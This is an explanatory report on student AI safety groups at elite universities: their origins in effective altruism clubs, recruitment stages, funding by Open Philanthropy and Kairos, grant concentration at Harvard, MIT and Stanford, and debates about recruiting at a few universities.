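# Student recruitment for AI safety at elite universities and its critics

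## Student AI safety groups and how they work

AI safety is the research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. It includes technical problems, such as finding out whether a model that behaves well in training will continue to do so afterwards, and questions for governments, such as what a company must test before it releases a system. An AI safety student group is a university club, usually run by students, that teaches the subject and helps its members enter the field. The groups focus mostly on the largest harms. *Our Mission*, a statement by Harvard's group, AISST, mentions chemical and biological weapons made with AI's help, and a world in which people have handed so many decisions to machines that they can no longer steer it.

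The funders of these groups think the field has too few workers. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that the number of people working full time on the risks of advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, and argues that the AI industry is still growing faster. The guide also acknowledges that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants. It says that only a small fraction of them have what employers want, that those few get several offers, and that senior posts can stay empty. The shortage is therefore of particular skills and experience, and students who hear that the field needs people may still face strong competition for jobs. 80,000 Hours also recruits for the field, so it is not a neutral source.

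Funders use the term field-building (some say capacity-building) for work meant to bring people into AI safety and train them. Universities are an obvious place to do this because students have not yet settled on a career, and most have never heard of careers in AI safety.

### From effective altruism clubs to separate groups

Many of the groups grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. EA already had clubs at dozens of universities, where students compared causes such as global poverty, farm animal welfare, pandemics and AI. Starting in 2022, the clubs' organizers, usually students, set up separate groups for AI.

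Stanford's EA club, for example, had been inviting more AI speakers to its Monday dinners and had held retreats and a reading course on AI. *The Tree of Life*, Mukobi's plan for a separate AI group, describes the problems that followed. Strangers came to the dinners because an email had advertised an AI speaker, and some of them had already heard of the club's introductory EA course and decided not to apply. Meanwhile, some members felt that the focus on AI left no room for other causes. In spring 2022 the organizers split off Stanford AI Alignment ("alignment" is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend). Mukobi reasoned that people can do this work without an EA outlook, and that EA would put off many students who might be good at it.

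The Harvard AI Safety Team started the same spring. In *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team*, a 2023 report for the student newspaper, Nyandoro traces it to Alexander Davies, an undergraduate who encountered the arguments about AI risk after he began machine learning research. The team followed a semester of outreach about threats to humanity's survival, which included free books, reading groups and weekly dinners. Davies wrote individually to people who had shown an interest. About fifteen Harvard and MIT students met weekly to read papers.

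By that autumn there were two organizations, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment, and a much bigger programme than anyone had planned. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022) reports over 230 applicants for an introductory course, about 130 people enrolled in 13 weekly sections, and about 60 still attending at the time of writing. More than a dozen organizers each gave over ten hours a week, the Harvard group opened an office, and all but one of the discussion leaders had done research on their group's topic. The MIT programmes, which started later and had no office, lost a far larger share of their participants. The organizers warned that smaller groups could not work on this scale. The Harvard group has since become the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) and has put its membership at around 95, from the college and several graduate schools.

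The EA club at Georgia Tech, a public technical university in Atlanta, was about six months old when it ran a reading course on AI safety in early 2022. About 30 of the 33 students who took part had no previous contact with the club. Gaurav Sett founded the separate AI Safety Initiative that year, according to a profile Georgia Tech published in April 2026, and more than 70 students now take its introductory course each semester.

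Some later groups started differently. The group at the University of British Columbia, in Vancouver, grew out of a three-day workshop in California in May 2024, where its founders met organizers from other universities. Lucy and Josh say in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that those organizers convinced them they could start a group.

Much of the published criticism concerns general EA groups and does not necessarily apply to AI safety groups. An EA group teaches a way of choosing between causes, and may ask students to rethink what they owe to strangers, animals and future people. An AI safety group starts from a chosen cause and spends most of its course on how AI systems work and how they fail. In practice the two overlap, because some organizers run both and some members belong to both. *AI Safety University Organizing* (2024), which collects the opinions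 of organizers from 13 groups, reports that they were unsure whether to distance themselves from EA. Some feared that EA's reputation would affect their own, while others valued the motivation and help that the two clubs gave each other. In a poll at an organizers' workshop, participants voted 9 to 3.5 against holding joint social events with the EA club.

### Funders, supporters and training programmes

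Most of the groups' outside money and advice comes from a few organizations. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety field-building. It describes a close partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports EA groups, also mentored organizers of AI safety groups for a time. Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024, took over that mentoring and now also funds the groups.

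MATS, a selective research training programme that many AI safety researchers have attended, began as a part-time project of Stanford students, according to 80,000 Hours. SPAR is a remote, part-time programme run by Kairos that pairs beginners with experienced researchers. Kairos reports that SPAR's autumn 2025 round had 309 participants in 55 countries. The Global Challenges Project, which has been part of Kairos since early 2026, holds three-day residential workshops on AI safety and biosecurity, mainly for students.

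AI safety groups and EA groups now generally get their funding through different organizations. Open Philanthropy handed its support for most AI safety groups to Kairos in July 2025, having already passed EA groups to CEA. Open Philanthropy said organizers do better with more active support than it could offer. Kairos's Pathfinder programme pays for food, rooms and events and gives each organizer a mentor. It is only for groups that focus on AI safety or policy.

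A student can first learn about the field in a club that Kairos funds, then attend a workshop that Kairos runs, and then do research in SPAR, another Kairos programme. Topaz, who announced the takeover of the workshops on Kairos's behalf, expected the programmes to supply one another with participants. This makes the path easier to follow, but a student may hear much the same view of the field at every step.

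### A year in a group

Organizers often describe recruitment as a funnel, in which each stage reaches fewer but more committed people than the last. Schedules vary between groups, but the order of the stages is fairly constant.

Groups start advertising early in the academic year, before students' timetables fill up. At the University of Virginia, VAISI invited students to a dinner meeting on 26 August 2026 and asked for course applications by 6 September. Groups rely mainly on email. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv's review of 2024-25 at Georgia Tech, reports that mailing lists for particular degrees and subjects brought the best return, ahead of campus screens and word of mouth. At Harvard and MIT in 2022, organizers also asked well-connected students to message their friends, and they presented alignment first as an interesting technical problem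 and second as a moral cause.

Organizers have not settled how frank their advertising should be. In the 2024 poll, they voted 9 to 0.5 that it should mention catastrophic risks, but 8 to 3.5 against being "as truthful as possible" if that included sounding "doomy". The second item combined honesty with gloom, so the votes against it may have been about tone. At this stage, students spend only an hour at a meeting and perhaps fifteen minutes on a form. Organizers like the form to take some effort because that screens out people who would soon leave.

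The **introductory fellowship** is a reading and discussion course that lasts several weeks. Despite the name, it is not a paid position. Georgia Tech's runs for six weeks, and groups of six to eight meet for ninety minutes a week. AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* runs for eight weeks, with two hours a week and a meal. There is often no homework, because many groups have found that people read more carefully when they read together at the meeting. The syllabus is usually based on a public course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, and covers how developers train models, how training can go wrong, what researchers can see inside a neural network, and plans for making stronger systems safe.

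Entry is often competitive. AISST has had more than a hundred applicants a semester and accepted around half of them, and it expects some knowledge of machine learning. The British Columbia group accepted 32 of 58 applicants in its first term.

The course may change fewer minds than organizers hope. At British Columbia, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 at the first session (22 answers) to 3.69 at the last (16 answers), while the median did not change. Some of this small rise could have come from less interested participants leaving. Josh, who had expected the arguments to move people more, suggested several explanations, including that the jobs did not feel attainable and that such ideas take months or years to sink in.

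During or after the course, organizers hold one-to-one talks with the participants who seem keenest or most able. In about half an hour, the student describes their plans and the organizer suggests classes, programmes and people to meet. Mukobi's plan for Stanford made these talks a regular part of membership, and organizers at Harvard and MIT put the strongest participants in touch with professional researchers. Advice can become pressure in these talks, because an organizer with firm views about what matters is speaking privately to someone undecided. Programmes use the word "conversion" for a person's move from interest to commitment, and usually count one when someone changes career, while critics use the word for persuasion that has gone too far.

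AISST generally expects students to finish the course and then submit a further application before they become members. Members can use a desk in its office at any hour, join weekly research discussions and get introductions to employers. Yixiong and Parv estimate that at Georgia Tech fewer than one in five course participants become engaged members, but that more than nine in ten engaged members and organizers came in through the course.

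MAIA, the MIT group, holds a weekend-long retreat with Harvard every semester, where students spend time with professors and people who work in the field. The Global Challenges Project runs workshops for students from many universities. Its notice for a 2025 session in Oxford, *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop*, set the ticket price at $35, including meals and lodging, for a group of 20 to 35 people. Organizers rate these events very highly. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reported that after the two Harvard and MIT retreats of 2022, several participants said they were much more likely to go into the field. The report came too soon to show how many still thought so a few months later, which would be more useful to know.

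The next step is a research project, which takes several hours a week for a term or a summer and usually requires some programming skill. Groups have struggled to run these projects. The Harvard and MIT groups paired 20 students with mentors in 2022, but started so late that most did little research. The Georgia Tech group lacked mentors for a long time. In 2025 it turned to the university's faculty for mentors and had experienced organizers manage the projects. Over 30 students responded, and six projects ran that summer. The British Columbia group tried two short project events, but nobody did a project at the first and only two people came to the second.

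**Referral to a training programme.** Because of this, the organizers consulted for *AI Safety University Organizing* generally preferred to send members on to programmes such as SPAR and MATS. Competition for places has become severe, even at SPAR, which is meant for beginners. Kairos (2026) received 6,000 applications for one round of SPAR, up from 2,400 six months before, and expected to accept well over 500 people, or roughly one for every twelve applications.

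The last stage is a job in AI safety. Georgia Tech lists alumni at Anthropic, the policy institute RAND, the evaluation group METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. Lucy and Josh knew of about seven former participants now active in AI safety and guessed that the group had played a part in some of those decisions. Kairos identified around 80 people who had moved into full-time posts after one of its programmes. None of these figures directly measures the counterfactual effect, the difference a programme made compared with what would have happened without it. A student who joins an AI safety club in the first week of term may well have been heading for the field already. This stage can also be the most demanding for students. Kairos has noticed more people making risky moves into the field, including leaving university before they finish.

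### What is in dispute

In this report, an elite university is one near the top of the usual rankings, such as Harvard, MIT or Stanford. AI safety groups also exist at large public universities and outside the United States, and Topaz invited organizers from anywhere in the world to apply to Pathfinder. The number of groups is a poor measure of how concentrated recruitment is at elite universities, because one group may have an office, visiting researchers and paid staff while another has only two volunteers. Kairos wants to support organizers worldwide and also to start new groups at "top universities".

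People also disagree about whether the groups' methods are fair to students, and someone who believes that AI is extremely dangerous can still object to how a club makes that case. The organizers are open about recruiting. Yixiong Hao, who co-directs the Georgia Tech group, told the university's news service that he has "higher leverage in convincing smart people to work on neglected problems" than in anything he could do directly. The disagreement is over whether students know what a free dinner is for, hear the case against as well as the case for, and get time to think before they change their plans.

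The remaining dispute is over how much talent the field misses by putting its clubs at famous universities. The field loses little if able students elsewhere find it through online courses and open programmes such as SPAR, but the loss could be large if most of them need someone on their own campus to tell them it exists. That loss would also be hard to measure, because the field has no records of people who never heard of it.

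## Grant lists and directories: where the money and the groups are

The preference for famous universities predates the separate AI safety groups. In 2021 CEA chose 19 EA groups, which it called focus university groups, for extra support. Any EA group could ask CEA for online resources, event money and advice. The 19 also got additional one-to-one calls with CEA staff, and CEA tried some new programmes with them.

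CEA chose groups mainly by their university's record of producing highly influential graduates (its examples were Nobel prize winners, politicians and major philanthropists). It also gave some weight to rankings, to whether the university was in a region of fast-growing influence, and to the group's own record and leadership. The 19 groups came from 16 universities, because some universities had more than one group (Harvard Law School had its own). Twelve of the universities were American: Harvard, Yale, Princeton, Columbia, Penn, MIT, Stanford, Caltech, Berkeley (the only public one), Chicago, Georgetown and Swarthmore. The others were Oxford, Cambridge, the London School of Economics and the University of Hong Kong.

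This concentration was deliberate, but it involved staff time more than money, and the groups taught EA in general, so the list cannot show where AI safety funding went. The list is relevant here because the early AI safety groups at Harvard, MIT and Stanford were all at focus universities.

CEA's next, more ambitious plan was to hire "Campus Specialists", who would spend at least two years building up a "Campus Centre" at a top university. It advertised the jobs in *A huge opportunity for impact*, and reasoned in *The recruitment opportunity* that such universities have hundreds of thousands of talented and altruistic people. CEA told applicants that they could be managing a multi-million dollar budget within three years. It closed the programme in 2022. CEA then relied mostly on mentoring that organizers anywhere could apply for, which reached 189 organizers in 34 countries in 2024. More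 recently it has gone back to trying more intensive support at a few pilot universities.

### The University Organizer Fellowship

In August 2022 Open Philanthropy launched the University Organizer Fellowship, which replaced a similar CEA programme and covered more kinds of group. Students and non-students could apply for money to run groups on EA, AI safety, rationality or longtermism (the view that the long-term future should weigh heavily in what people do now). Applicants could choose any college or university in the world, or apply without a particular one in mind. Bergal and Zabel, who announced the fellowship for Open Philanthropy, said they had so far offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers they had evaluated.

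On paper, the fellowship was somewhat easier to get in a remote place than at Harvard. Bergal, who wrote that part of the announcement, wanted organizers to be open-minded and to understand their subject well, but was willing to relax both requirements in countries or regions far from any centre of EA activity. Fewer people there would have come across the ideas, and a better organizer was less likely to turn up in the next few years. Bergal also thought that organizers so far away would have less effect on the culture of the wider community.

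The pay was high for student work. Under its first terms, Open Philanthropy offered American undergraduates $45,000 to $80,000 a year at the full-time rate and everyone else $60,000 to $95,000, with part-time organizers paid in proportion. For a 40-hour week, the undergraduate range is about $22 to $38 an hour. A group could also get $2,000 to $40,000 a year for expenses. The exact stipend depended on the cost of living, the role, the person's track record and the university. Open Philanthropy may have considered the university in order to pay more at famous ones, or only to adjust for what students earned locally.

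Open Philanthropy later revised these terms, listing typical undergraduate pay in the United States as $21 to $27 an hour and no longer including the university among the factors that set it. Most grants went to people, largely students, who worked 15 hours a week or less. An American undergraduate working 15 hours a week at $27 an hour would have received about $400 a week, so the annual salaries in the first advertisement are a misleading guide to what most student organizers earned.

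By April 2024 Open Philanthropy had recommended approximately $5,873,322 to members of the fellowship. Its published list of places where it had supported groups has 122 entries. Several universities, including Durham, Manchester and Maastricht, appear twice under slightly different names, and some city groups probably overlap with a university in the same city. That leaves roughly 110 separate places in about 30 countries. Only about a third of the entries are American.

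Harvard, Stanford, Oxford and Yale are on the list, and so are Hunter College, a public college in New York City, and Lupane State University in Zimbabwe. Open Philanthropy also supported organizers at Louisiana State University, Hanoi University of Science and Technology, and Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology in Kenya. This list is evidence against the claim that the funders ignored everything outside a dozen elite universities.

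The list shows how widely the grants were spread, but not how much went to each university. Open Philanthropy did not publish those amounts, so Lupane State and Harvard each have one line regardless of what they received. The list also mixes EA groups with AI safety groups and rarely indicates which kind a university had, though Groningen's entry does name the AI safety group. Dividing the total by 110 gives an average of about $53,000 per place, but the typical place may have received much less if a few groups with several paid organizers took a large share.

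The list includes all of CEA's 16 focus universities except Caltech, Hong Kong and MIT. Open Philanthropy did not present the list as complete, so a university's absence proves little. MIT is missing because Open Philanthropy was funding the group there in another way.

### Grants to particular universities

The fellowship made grants to individuals. Student groups backed by a legally established organization could get money in other ways, and a nonprofit called the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative backed the groups at Harvard and MIT. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* records a grant of $1,170,000 in October 2024 for the two groups' operating costs, equal to a fifth of everything the fellowship had paid out across all its universities by April 2024.

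In December 2023 Good Ventures awarded $612,470 for the MIT group's operating costs and office space. Open Philanthropy recommended $550,000 for AI safety education and outreach to Harvard students and, separately, $143,751 to rent an office for the MIT group. That office grant alone was more than three times the most a group could usually expect from the fellowship for a year's expenses.

These four grants total about $2.48 million for students at two universities, an average of $1.24 million per university. The average place on the fellowship list received about $53,000. The largest grant came six months after Open Philanthropy last updated the fellowship record, so the periods do not match exactly. The other three grants still average about $650,000 per university, roughly twelve times the fellowship average. The gap may be a little wider, since Harvard is also on the fellowship list and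 its organizers' stipends would be extra.

Two more grants benefited Harvard and MIT students only in part, so it would be wrong to count them in full. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* describes a grant of $387,741 for outreach and courses, including support for the two student groups. Open Philanthropy also recommended $284,629 for machine learning bootcamps, some of them in Berkeley, and for a student research programme at Harvard and MIT.

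Stanford also received large sums, but little of the money was for a student club. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* records a grant of $1.5 million over two years, awarded in January 2021 to support student education about global catastrophic risks. Stanford faculty members Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, who taught the course "Preventing Human Extinction", planned to spend it on student fellowships, research, career events, speakers and support for faculty. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* records a later gift of $630,000. With this funding, Stanford students curious about these risks could find courses, paid research and professors on campus, which a volunteer group elsewhere could hardly match.

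The separate grants to groups at Oxford and Cambridge were much smaller than those to groups at Harvard, MIT and Stanford, although the universities are equally famous. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub* describes a grant of £164,884, about $210,000, to a network of students and professionals in Cambridge. Longterm Wiki's *Oxford AI Safety Initiative*, a page on a website that collects funders' grant records, lists two grants to the Oxford group totalling £23,575, or about $30,500, for access to a shared office. Both universities are also on the fellowship list, so their organizers probably had other money.

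These grants are the strongest evidence of concentration in the funding records. They are not a full account of spending by university, since a group at a less famous university may have received its own grant. They also do not show why the money went where it did. Open Philanthropy may have valued Harvard and MIT students more highly. Or the groups there may have grown early, as the 230 applicants in autumn 2022 suggest, and a funder may then have paid for what already existed. Both could be true, and they would be hard to separate because a group can grow more easily at a famous university.

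### The end of undergraduate pay

Open Philanthropy stopped offering stipends to undergraduate organizers who applied after 31 December 2024. Rose (2024) called this a difficult decision in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*. Open Philanthropy had surveyed the organizers it funded and found that stipends substantively increased their motivation, their hours and how effective they thought they were. Some could not have organized without the money. But organizers also reported that other students often took a mildly or moderately negative view of the pay, and some were reluctant to mention it. Rose thought that people who already had to explain unusual ideas should not have to defend their wages as well. Rose did not cite the argument that pay distorts an organizer's own judgment.

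Habryka objected to the decision in a reply to the announcement, arguing that if paying organizers was cost-effective, stopping in order to look frugal was wasteful and set a strange example for clubs that teach cost-effectiveness. David T, another commenter, answered that the surveys had shown only that paid organizers did more, not that they were better value.

A third commenter, Jason, argued that unpaid organizing is easier for students whose families support them, and that it helps them get jobs in a competitive field. He suggested keeping stipends for organizers with financial need and capping the stipends at the normal student wage. Students who work to pay their way are more common at a public college like Hunter than at Harvard, so the change may have hurt groups outside the elite universities more. That is a guess, because Rose did not break the survey results down by university.

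Open Philanthropy continued to pay graduate students who ran AI safety groups, non-students who organized full time, and the groups' expenses. A group with professional staff and an office therefore lost little, while one run entirely by undergraduates lost all its paid time. For 2025, Open Philanthropy said groups commonly requested between $2,000 and $10,000 a year for expenses, though some larger groups needed more. Earlier terms had gone up to $40,000.

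EA groups moved to CEA at the same time, so later counts no longer mix them with AI safety groups. This makes recruitment into AI safety easier to measure.

### Kairos and the growth of Pathfinder

In October 2024, Open Philanthropy gave Kairos $886,285 for advising, workshops, residencies and mentoring, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project*. Kairos took over the funding of AI safety groups in July 2025. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced that Pathfinder would replace both the University Organizer Fellowship and Kairos's earlier mentoring programme.

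The handover by itself probably did little to change which groups got money. Kairos said that the bar for entry would be broadly similar to Open Philanthropy's and that groups would receive about as much as before. But most groups would now spend from a fixed-limit card managed by another nonprofit, whereas organizers had previously been paid through their own bank accounts.

By Kairos's count, Pathfinder had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries in autumn 2025. If each fellow belonged to one university, at least 37 of the 51 had only one fellow. By this measure, support was spread thinly across many universities. Kairos's home page, *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale*, gives totals to date of more than 120 organizers supported and more than 40 new groups incubated. Pathfinder's publicity quotes former participants from Oxford, Cornell and Chicago, but also from Durham, Turin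 and Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil.

Some of the biggest groups may be missing from the 51, however, because experienced organizers who do not need a mentor can apply instead for Pathfinder Support Grants, which fund a group's general budget. Long-established groups are the most likely to have such organizers. The count of fellows also does not measure how much money groups receive.

AI safety groups also seem to have spread to fewer countries than EA groups. Pathfinder covered 11 countries, while CEA's mentoring reached 34 in 2024 and Open Philanthropy's mixed list includes about 30. The comparison is rough because Pathfinder's figure covers one semester and the others cover a year or more. Kairos accepts fellows from anywhere, so the narrower spread may come from who applies. Applicants must know enough about AI risk to explain it to a beginner, and must be leading a group or planning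 to found one. Few students meet both conditions in a country where nobody teaches the subject.

Pathfinder has grown quickly since. Kairos (2026) reports that it went from 15 organizers a semester to over 100, and that Coefficient Giving has now committed $50 million to Kairos for two years. To put that in proportion, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to all its work on technical AI safety, security and field-building, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Half of the Kairos grant, one year's worth, is about 15 per cent of that. (The share of current spending is lower, because Coefficient Giving has substantially increased its giving since.)

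Kairos will spend the $50 million on student groups, the SPAR research programme, workshops, a residency for people who do not do research, an incubator for new organizations and a shared database of promising candidates. It gives one figure for all of these, so readers cannot work out how much will go to student groups or to any one university.

Kairos says it is putting more money into university groups because it now thinks its best participants start making a difference in five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it used to assume. It plans to fund regional organizers, each serving a larger number of groups, who could help small groups that have no experienced person nearby. But it also plans to start more groups at "top universities", which could add to the existing concentration, depending on how far down the rankings "top" extends.

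### Universities without a group

Kairos funds the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, whose *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (16 July 2026) counts AI safety groups at 37 of the top 100 US universities. About 200,000 students attend top-30 universities that have no group. The Initiative compiled the data by hand.

The Initiative blames the way groups start. A founder must have heard of AI safety at a university where no group teaches it, know that support such as Pathfinder exists, and be willing to take on the work and the public role. Few students meet all three conditions, and hardly anyone has looked for those who nearly do. The Initiative's staff plan to search social media and online communities, hold short introductory calls, and help the students they choose to find co-organizers and apply to Pathfinder.

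Only 37 of the top 100 American universities have a group. This does not show that recruitment is evenly spread, because the count leaves out the several thousand other American colleges. Showing that groups are concentrated at the top would require the proportion among those colleges too. That proportion is almost certainly far below 37 per cent, since Pathfinder, the main funder of such groups, had fellows at only 51 universities worldwide in autumn 2025.

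The AI Safety Seeding Initiative acknowledges that a group's effect varies with its quality, which the count does not measure. It names the groups at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Boston University as strong groups outside the top tier of universities. Its two leaders founded groups at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Santa Barbara, both public universities that were not on CEA's list in 2021.

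The Initiative has published a list of 36 priority schools, which reaches well beyond CEA's 16:

- Fourteen are private research universities, among them Duke, Penn, Johns Hopkins, Notre Dame, Northeastern and Brigham Young.
- Ten are public, including Ohio State, Texas A&M, Penn State, Michigan State and the University of Georgia.
- Ten are small private colleges, such as Williams, Pomona, Wellesley and Grinnell.
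- The remaining two, Howard and Spelman, are historically Black institutions.

Most of the schools on the list are selective, and the small colleges are among the most selective in the country. Some are easier to get into, such as Michigan State, which admits most of its applicants. A group there could reach tens of thousands of students who would never have counted as an elite audience. The list includes no community colleges and none of the regional public universities that teach a large share of American students. It also omits Hunter College, where Open Philanthropy once supported organizers.

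Nine of the 36 appear on Open Philanthropy's list for 2022 to 2024: Duke, Penn, Vanderbilt, William & Mary, the University of Southern California, Harvey Mudd, Claremont McKenna, Swarthmore and Williams. Penn and Swarthmore had also been CEA focus universities. The groups at the nine may have been EA groups that never produced an AI safety offshoot, or AI safety groups that collapsed when their organizers graduated. A university on the older list did not necessarily have an AI safety group two years later, which further weakens that list as evidence of wide recruitment into AI safety.

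The project has so far focused on American universities. Asked about this, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative cited its limited capacity, its familiarity with American universities and the influence of the United States, and said it was moving towards working worldwide. It also accepts referrals from universities not on its list, including foreign ones. Its staff look for founders at the 36 priority schools, but students elsewhere have to hear about the Initiative and write to it themselves.

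## The theoretical argument for recruiting at a few universities, and replies to it

Funders who favour famous universities have rarely set out their whole argument in one place. Put together from what they have written, it has five premises:

- Recruiting one equally able person can do as much good as a career of one's own.
- A few people do most of the valuable work.
- Those people are more common at selective universities.
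- A student group needs a critical mass of able members.
- Graduates of famous universities gain influence more easily.

The value of a recruit and the rarity of exceptional people are reasons to recruit selectively at any university. The argument for choosing Harvard over Ohio State has to rest on density, critical mass and influence.

### The multiplier argument

Bergal, who makes field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, gave a version of the multiplier argument in 2026. If someone who could work on AI risk first spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on it for life, the field gets nearly two careers instead of one. Bergal calls this version naive because the gain depends on how good the recruiter's own work would have been and how easily people of similar talent can be persuaded. Bergal thinks persuasion is quite feasible, largely because people in the field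 so often credit a particular programme or group with their choice of career.

CEA had earlier made a similar argument in dollars, when it advertised for Campus Specialists. It assumed a good specialist would help produce ten highly engaged people a year, each of whom would add $2 million of value a year over a 40-year career. Discounting future value at 20% a year, CEA valued each year's group of ten at around $80 million. It expected the true figure to be several times lower, since some of the ten would have become highly engaged anyway. But a new specialist in the United States earned $80,000 at most, so even a tenth of the estimate would be a hundred times the salary.

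The result therefore depends mostly on the $2 million. CEA based its estimate on a rough figure from 80,000 Hours for the most impactful jobs, and a recruit who takes an ordinary job might add far less. Because the discount rate is high, a first-year student who starts work in four years is also worth only about half as much, on these assumptions, as someone who could start now.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, is a favourite example. According to 80,000 Hours, it has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full time in the field. If the courses made each of those only about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot's seven staff would be responsible for nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption. The 1,000 is close to 80,000 Hours' own estimate for the whole field in 2025, so either the two figures count jobs differently or a very large share of the field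 has taken a BlueDot course. Some of the 1,000 had probably decided to work on AI safety before they enrolled. BlueDot's courses are not tied to any campus, so the example supports recruiting in general more than it supports clubs at famous universities.

A recruiter's impact also includes any harm the recruit goes on to do. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by a leader of the MATS training programme, argues that people who start organizations and training programmes deserve more status because of their multiplier effects. A critic replied that the central examples of founders in AI safety are the people who started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind. Someone who thinks those companies have made the world more dangerous could accept the multiplier argument and conclude that past recruitment did great damage.

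The value of recruiting also depends on the number of places available. The MATS essay reports that applications from prospective fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the research talent reaching the field was growing only 1.25-fold. If both trends continued, an applicant's chance of getting a place would fall by about 30% a year. An extra applicant who got in would then often take a place that someone else would have filled, so the field would gain only the difference in quality between them. That difference could still be large if some people are far more productive than others.

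### Heavy-tailed talent

A quantity is heavy-tailed when a few very large cases make up much of the total. Wealth is heavy-tailed, unlike height. *How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd, 2021) reports that the top 0.5% of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two-thirds of the total market value. The top 1% of bestselling authors stay on the *New York Times* list over 25 times longer than the median bestselling author.

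If the top 1% of people in AI safety did half of its valuable work, each of them would do, on average, as much as 99 of the others. A funder who could recognize such people in advance should then spend heavily to find them. But company values and weeks on the bestseller list are known only afterwards, while an organizer has to judge a nineteen-year-old before any such results exist. Daniel and Todd treat prediction as a separate question. They found signs that differences are both predictable and heavy-tailed in some areas, such as scientific citations and awards, but little direct evidence about ordinary jobs. The share of output produced by the top 1% also ranges from about 3% to 80%, depending on the field.

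Todd, who summarized the review in 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), thinks these differences are important and often underappreciated, but "also often oversold".

Another difficulty is that early success can make later success easier. Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis (2026), in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, studied fighter pilots' victories, American scientists' research grants and Olympic medals. They start from the problem that heavy-tailed success may come from skill that had a fair chance to accumulate or from an early lead that kept growing. Two equally able researchers can end up with very different careers if the first grant makes the second easier to win. In AI safety, an office, a mentor and an introduction to an employer might have the same effect. Funders who provide those things mainly at Harvard would then find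 many of their most successful people there, though the same support could have produced some of them elsewhere.

### How common suitable people are

Zabel, who then made grants for Open Philanthropy, told CEA that there might be no better place to recruit people to EA than a top university. Her reason was that so many extremely gifted people, and people who will become influential, spend several years together there at the age when they take on new values and career plans.

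A sceptic can accept this and still say that most able students are elsewhere. Even if many Harvard students are suitable, they may be a tiny share of all suitable students. An organizer can choose a campus by how common suitable students are there, but a funder deciding how much to spend on campuses rather than online courses needs to know how many suitable people the campuses leave out.

Much also depends on what "suitable" means. *Most Ivy-smart students aren't at Ivy-tier schools*, an essay by a recent Georgetown graduate, measures ability by scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test. At about 50 colleges, at least a quarter of students scored 1510 or more, the median at Harvard and Princeton. Students with such scores are therefore at most twice as common at Harvard as at the other colleges, and any of the 50 with twice Harvard's enrolment would have at least as many of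 them.

The gap may be much wider with a higher bar. One commenter on the essay knew about 40 people who had attended academic olympiad camps or reached the finals of research contests, and all but one or two were at top-10 universities. However, a person's acquaintances are not a random sample. Other commenters looked up where 32 recent winners of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, earned their undergraduate degrees. Nine had attended a top-10 American university, Oxford or Cambridge, which is a lot for a dozen universities, but the other 23 (72%) had studied elsewhere.

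The same question came up in a dispute about EA clubs. Lemien (2022), in *Should EA shift away (a bit) from elite universities?*, counted about 63,000 undergraduates at the eight Ivy League universities and 287,000 at the eight largest universities in a national top 50. The two groups would contain equal numbers of suitable students if such students were about 4.6 times as common in the Ivy League. Marcel D, who had run an EA club at the University of Mississippi, guessed in reply that the ratio was 5 to 20. At 5, the two groups would have nearly equal numbers of suitable students, and at 20 the Ivy League would have over four times as many. But Marcel D was comparing elite universities with middle-ranking ones like Mississippi, and the gap is probably smaller for Lemien's eight large universities, which included UCLA, Texas and Illinois.

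In a discussion of *On elitism in EA*, someone who hires for the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities said that, after perhaps 10,000 applicants for more than 50 positions, attending an elite university seemed to have no relation to test results, hiring or later success. Another commenter, who had seen some of the hiring rounds, was surprised because they had counted five people from elite universities among 12 staff on one team. The first commenter then found that 13 of 41 research and executive staff had attended a top-25 university, and acknowledged that this might weaken the claim. Nobody could check the claim because Rethink Priorities did not record applicants' universities.

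Even a careful finding of no relation would not settle whether talented students are more concentrated at some universities. An employer who already has an applicant's test result may learn nothing more from the name of the university, but an organizer deciding where to put up posters has no test results to use.

### An example with two sets of universities

All the numbers in this example are invented. Set A has 20,000 students, and 5% of them, or 1,000, are suitable for work in AI safety. Set B has 480,000 students, and 0.5% of them, or 2,400, are suitable. An organizer who contacts 1,000 students at random will find 50 suitable people in A and 5 in B, so A yields ten times as many for the same effort. A can therefore be the better place to spend the next hour even though 71% of all the suitable people are in B.

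An organizer who cared only about yield would stay in A until 90% of its suitable students had joined. Once 900 of the 1,000 have joined, the other 100 make up roughly 0.5% of the about 19,100 students left, the same rate as in B.

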